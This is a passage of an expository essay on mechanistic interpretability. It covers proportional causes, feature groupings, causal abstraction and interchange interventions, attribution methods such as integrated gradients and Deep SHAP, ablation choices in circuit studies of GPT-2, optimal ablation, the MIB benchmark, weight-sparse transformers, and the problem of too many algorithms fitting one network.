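Someone must decide how much an input can change before it counts as a different feature value, just as they must decide how much a credit score can change before it counts as a different prediction. The merging formula shows how a grouping affects the attribution scores, but not which grouping suits a particular model. Philosophers of causation have long worked on a general version of this problem.

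### The pigeon and the shade of red

In a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that it is misleading to say the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red. Saying that it pecked because the target was coloured is too general, because the pigeon ignores blue. Proportionality requires a cause to include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more, so the cause here is that the target was red.

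The philosopher James Woodward defines a cause as a variable that, if we intervened to change it, would in some circumstances change another variable. Both the exact shade and the redness of the target meet this definition, so he also discusses what makes a good choice of variables. One criterion is proportionality, and another is stability, which means that the relation still holds when background conditions change.

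The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects that interventionism alone doesn't select the level of description. If a good explanation answers many questions about what would have happened otherwise, the exact shade does at least as well as "red", because anyone who knows how the pigeon responds to every shade also knows how it responds to red. Proportionality doesn't fully solve the problem. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so a variable with only those two values contains no irrelevant distinctions, but it leaves out that the pigeon pecks at other shades of red too. Requiring variables to cover every colour the target might have had would exclude this one, but then someone has to decide which colours those are.

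A single baseline also cannot show whether a pigeon pecks only at scarlet or at other colours too. If the baseline is a cyan target, colour gets all the credit for the pecking in both cases. The range of alternatives is easier to state for a model than for a pigeon, because a tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens and an application form accepts only certain values.

### Tokens, phrases and places

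Suppose a language model reads a story set in Los Angeles and names the state as California. If the token "Angeles" becomes "Alamos", the answer should change to New Mexico, so the token affects the answer. But it does so as part of a name, so the whole name is a better unit for attribution.

The exact phrase is still too specific, like "scarlet", because the answer would also be California if the story said "LA" or "San Diego". The proportional cause is that the text names a place in California.

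Getting from tokens to this cause takes two steps. The first merges variables, combining the tokens of the name into one feature, as when an analyst groups columns. The second merges values, treating different names as equivalent, as when an analyst puts ages into bins. Geiger and colleagues add a third operation, leaving variables out, and prove that these three can construct any simplification of the kind they study.

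Whether the phrase is the right unit depends on the model. A cruder model might output "California" whenever the input contains the token "Angeles", even in a story about Port Angeles, which is in Washington state. For that model, the token is the proportional cause, because the rest of the phrase doesn't affect the answer.

### A test for groupings

Let G be a group of features, and let h be a rule that gives the group a single high-level value, such as the state that a place name refers to. The grouping fits the model f if every change that leaves the high-level value alone also leaves the output alone:

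f(x_G, x_rest) = f(x′_G, x_rest) whenever h(x_G) = h(x′_G)

This must hold for every setting of the features outside the group.

The earlier model of default risk, σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), counts short payment delays in x₁ and long ones in x₂. The total number of delays, x₁ + x₂, fails the test because two short delays and two long delays have the same total but add 2 and 4 to the sum inside σ. The weighted total x₁ + 2x₂ passes, so late payments are a good unit for this model only if each long delay counts double.

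Any group passes if h keeps every combination of values separate, just as the target's exact shade perfectly predicts the pecking. Proportionality rules this out by also requiring that any two high-level values lead to different outputs in at least some cases. Together, the two requirements determine which combinations should share a value and when bins are harmless. The bins "below 50" and "50 and over" meet both requirements for a decision tree that splits age only at 50, but if a model adds two points for every year, any bin that contains two different ages fails.

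Exact fits are rare in trained models, so researchers also measure a simplification's error. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the full model adds two whole numbers and the simple one adds only multiples of ten. If the inputs and the full model's sum are both rounded down to multiples of ten, the simple model's answer is 10 too low whenever the inputs' last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

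The test determines the high-level value of a group, but more than one grouping can pass it. In the model a·b·c, one can merge a and b into the product ab, or b and c into bc. Changing the inputs can't distinguish these groupings, so finding out which product a network computes requires intervening inside it.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction extends the test to a network's internal steps. It starts with a simple causal model, such as "add x and y, then add z", and an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

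τ(L under i) = H under ω(i)

Here L is the network and H is the simple model. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the simple model's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the simple model. In words, intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening.

The usual way to check this is an interchange intervention. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers and returns 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). To find out whether a certain group of neurons holds x + y, they record its values while the network processes another input, (4, 5, 6). They then run the network on (1, 2, 3) again but put the recorded values in place of the group's own. The new output depends on what the neurons contribute:

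| What the neurons contribute | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

If the output matches the prediction for x + y on all pairs of inputs, the neurons play the role of that sum. Finding the sum in the neurons would alone be weaker evidence. In another network from the same paper, one neuron holds x + y perfectly, but the output depends instead on a different neuron that holds the sum of all three numbers.

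Interchange interventions can also separate groupings that the input test can't. Take a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

output = 1 − |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

This example is simplified from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and 1 if they differ, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for x₃ and x₄. The output is 1 if both pairs match or neither does.

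The group {x₁, x₂} passes the input test with the high-level value "x₁ equals x₂", and {x₁, x₃} also passes with the value "x₁ equals x₃". Both pass because the output is 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1, so flipping any two inputs together leaves it unchanged.

We can test whether the neurons h₁ and h₂ hold "x₁ equals x₂" or "x₁ equals x₃" by running the network on (0, 0, 0, 0), where the output is 1, and replacing their values with those from (1, 0, 1, 0). The output should fall to 0 if they hold "x₁ equals x₂", which is true only in the first input, and stay at 1 if they hold "x₁ equals x₃", which is true in both. The network returns 1 − |1 − 0| = 0, which supports "x₁ equals x₂". The results for the other 255 ordered pairs of inputs also agree with it. No set of these four neurons can hold "x₁ equals x₃", because all four are 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and x₁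 equals x₃ only in the first.

Trained networks rarely pass every such test, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues instead looked for the largest set of examples on which an algorithm matched the network perfectly. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences had a fixed structure, so a known algorithm could find the answer by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. For each phrase, they tested many groups of neurons by swapping their values between all pairs of 1,000 examples.

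For most phrases, the algorithm matched BERT on a substantial set of examples. It matched an older type of network on much smaller sets, and that network answered only 46% of the test questions correctly, compared with 88% for BERT. The researchers also used probes, small models trained to read a given piece of information from the neurons. The probes could read the relation between the sentences' objects from almost every place tested in BERT, but swaps showed that the relation affected the answer in only a few places.

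### What integrated gradients measures inside a network

Geiger and colleagues also give IG a causal interpretation. Each gradient measures the effect of a very small increase in one neuron alone, so each score summarises the effects of real interventions. They contrast IG with probes in this respect.

In their next example, a network adds four numbers. One neuron holds the sum of the first two, another holds the sum of the last two, and the output adds the two neurons. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons hold 7 and the output is 14. With a zero baseline, IG gives each neuron a score of 7, so the scores can't show that the neurons depend on different inputs. An interchange intervention reveals this difference by replacing a neuron's value with the value it takes on a second input. If the second input is (1, 1, 5, 2), only the first two numbers change. Swapping in the first neuron's value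 changes the output to 2 + 7 = 9, while swapping in the second neuron's value leaves it at 14.

Geiger and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in IG, because any single number per neuron would have the same limitation. The impossibility theorem describes a different limitation, which concerns how a model's output responds to its inputs. Here that response is completely known, but the scores still don't show how the network produces it.

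*Causal Abstraction* describes how IG can calculate the result of an interchange intervention on a whole layer, using the layer's values on the second input as the baseline. By completeness, the scores add up to the original output minus the output after the swap. But running the model once with the swapped values gives the same total without integrals, and how IG divides that total among the neurons still depends on its path.

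### Two ways to multiply three numbers

Scores that depend only on the input–output function can't distinguish a network that computes (a·b)·c from one that computes a·(b·c). Deep SHAP, the fast approximation of Shapley values, works through a network layer by layer, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that its scores depend on the order of multiplication. Like DeltaTrace, it splits the credit equally at each multiplication. For the input (1, 1, 1) and a zero baseline, a, b and c get these scores:

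| Network | Baseline Shapley and IG | Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| (a·b)·c | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| a·(b·c) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

Sundararajan and Najmi object that Deep SHAP's scores violate symmetry, since a, b and c are interchangeable in the function. But the two networks compute that function differently. If each network runs on (1, 2, 3), with the product it computes first replaced by that product's value on (4, 5, 6), the network that multiplies a by b first returns 4·5·3 = 60, and the one that multiplies b by c first returns 1·5·6 = 30.

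The interventions we consider determine which scores better describe the causal structure. If we change only the inputs, the two networks behave identically, so they should get the same scores. Deep SHAP's score of 1/2 for c in the first network would wrongly make c look more important than a, even though setting either to 0 removes the whole output.

Deep SHAP responds to the order of multiplication, which is an advantage for studying changes inside the network. Its scores for (a·b)·c are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These equal the Owen values for the groups {a, b} and {c}, with the grouping coming from the network instead of the analyst. However, one can't work out the order from the scores, because the model (a + b + 2c)/4 gets the same ones without multiplying any features together. In ((a·b)·c)·d, the scores are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so a feature gets less credit just because the network uses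 it earlier. Neither list describes the internal steps well. For (a·b)·c, the description "multiply a by b, then multiply the result by c" is short and correctly predicts the effects of changing the inputs and of changing the product a·b.

### Ablation is a choice of baseline

Researchers who look inside language models often search for circuits, small parts of a network that account for most of its performance on a particular task. To test a circuit, they disable, or ablate, everything outside it and check whether the network can still do the task. They have to choose what replaces the disabled activations, which is the baseline problem again, and which parts of the network to treat as units, which is the problem of granularity.

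*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much these choices mattered for a well-known circuit in GPT-2. The circuit's task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, Mary. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, measured how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John". When they disabled everything outside the circuit, 87% of this preference remained.

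They had used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over similar sentences with three different names. Resampling instead takes the activation from one such sentence, much as marginal removal fills in missing inputs from another case. They had also disabled whole nodes, such as attention heads, although they had described the circuit as a set of edges, the connections between nodes. Miller and colleagues varied these and other choices:

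| Change to the test | Effect on the measured percentage |
|---|---|
| Disable edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, but statistically clear only for nodes |
| Disable activations at all word positions, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Substantially higher |

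The researchers matched the original description most closely when they disabled edges and respected the circuit's word positions. The median was then well above 100%, meaning the restricted network favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. Results also varied widely between sentences, so the average could be good even if many individual matches were poor.

Miller and colleagues studied zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros, in tiny networks that a program had built to carry out known algorithms. One of these networks calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling, which replaces activations with those from another text, preserves them, while zero ablation destroys them. The connection is therefore part of the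 correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier study had searched for the circuit with resampling but checked the result against the circuit for zero ablation, and its three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and treated connections as the units, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

Even with complete knowledge of a network, which parts perform a task depends on the alternative behavior the task is compared with. In the sentence about John and Mary, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all. Averaging over sentences with other names leaves that mechanism in place and tests only how the model chooses the name.

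### A replacement that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to make the choice less arbitrary. They distinguish two ways replacing an activation can harm a network. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a resampled activation may indicate a different name from the one the rest of the network is processing.

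Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest to the originals on average. A constant can't carry information about the particular input, so the replacement removes all the information the component carried about it. It has been proved that no other input-independent replacement does less damage on average. Any additional damage from zeros, means or resampling must therefore come from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives the rest of the network misleading information about the input.

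Two small examples show the difference. In the first, a component A is 0 or 1, equally often, and the rest of the network simply returns A. In the second, A is −1 or 1, equally often, and the rest of the network returns A². The table gives the average squared error after each kind of replacement:

| Network's output | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
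| A² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second example, the output is always 1, so the information in A makes no difference. Zero and mean ablation still make A look important, because they set it to 0, a value it never takes.

Li and Janson tested the method on the task with the two names. For the median component of GPT-2, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as resampling. When they searched for circuits with 1,000 edges, using the best constants outside the circuit gave 62% lower error than using means and 88% lower error than resampling.

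This is strong evidence that other kinds of ablation often measure the disturbance they cause. But replacing a component with the best constant measures how well the network could do without that component's information about the specific input. A component that always sends the same necessary signal would get an importance of zero, because the best constant is that signal. The constants contain nothing about the individual sentence, but the researchers fit them to the task, so a small circuit may do well partly because the constants around it support that task.

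### A common benchmark and sparser networks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) deals with the variety of tests by fixing the choices for everyone. The benchmark compares interpretability methods on four tasks: completing sentences with a name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It specifies which alternative inputs supply the replacement activations for each input. One part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find circuits, and the other tests whether they can find the neurons, or combinations of neurons, that hold a given variable of a simple causal model.

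In the circuit part, the benchmark tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. It also gives separate scores for finding the parts that help the network do the task and for reproducing the network's behaviour, which also requires the parts that work against the right answer. Earlier studies had often mixed these two goals.

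The best methods for finding circuits either estimated the effects of swaps from gradients or learned which edges to keep. Distributed alignment search was the best method for finding variables. It learns a rotation of a layer's coordinates so that a few of the new axes behave like the variable under interchange interventions. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method that breaks activations down into many features without a target variable, did no better than individual neurons.

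These comparisons are fairer than ones where each research team chooses its own test, but they hold only for the chosen alternatives. As Mueller and colleagues say, the alternative input largely defines the task. For instance, if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over that random name, which differs from producing the right name from nothing.

Another approach is to train networks whose own variables are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated. The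 circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit it uses has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. An attribution over tokens could show that the opening mark mattered. The circuit also shows that the model represents the mark's position and type as separate variables and uses them differently.

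Sparse models take a lot of compute to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In early experiments, to help explain an ordinary model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned mappings between the two models' activations.

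### When too many algorithms fit

All of this assumes that finding an alignment between a network and an algorithm is informative. Philosophers debated a similar idea long before the current research. Under an early definition, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the steps correspond. Critics replied that if the mapping can be chosen freely, almost any system carries out almost any computation. Causal abstraction is stricter because the mapping must also predict the effects of interventions, but the problem returns if the mapping and the interventions can be complicated enough.

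The earlier network compared x₁ with x₂, compared x₃ with x₄, and then compared the results. In an example from Geiger and colleagues (2025), another network stores the result of the first comparison in D₁ and calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs in D₂. No neuron stores the result of comparing x₃ with x₄. But that comparison is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so one can define a variable B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂". Setting B₂ to true then means making D₂ equal to D₁, whatever D₁ is. With this definition, this network responds to interventions exactly as the three-comparison algorithm does. It therefore counts as comparing x₃ with x₄ separately only if an intervention may make one neuron follow another, rather than just set a neuron to a fixed value.

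In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved much more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. On the task with the two names, they achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This is possible because the mapping can compute the algorithm's variables itself. If every input leaves a different pattern in a layer, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from the pattern, calculate what the variables should be, and choose a replacement pattern that leads to the output the algorithm would give.

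Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a related problem the same year. When they listed all candidate explanations of very small networks, they found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could fit the same network.

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as assigning variables to individual neurons, but that can be too strict. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example of a network that passes on two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Each neuron mixes both inputs, but rotating the coordinates back separates them perfectly. Many researchers therefore allow rotations and other linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues worry that allowing only linear mappings may still exclude real structure, and want experiments to decide which mappings are useful. After Sutter's result, a high accuracy means little unless the researcher also says how flexible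 the mapping was. Fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network gives a useful comparison.

One network can also have several correct descriptions, just as a program that trains a neural network can be described as using gradient descent, a particular version of gradient descent, or that version with particular settings. These descriptions differ only in detail. Several descriptions are a problem only when two at the same level of detail disagree about which variables exist, as with B₂.

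Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to such cases. A mapping should work on inputs that weren't used to find it. *MIB* applies a version of this standard with a private set of test questions, which for the two-name task includes names that don't appear in the public data. A mapping that only fits patterns in the public data should do badly on these questions.

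A more demanding check is to predict something surprising about the unaltered model. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If that is right, a long list should weaken the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability did too, so the mistake alone doesn't prove that a model uses this circuit. But the prediction could be tested by running the whole network on ordinary inputs, without an ablation or a mapping.
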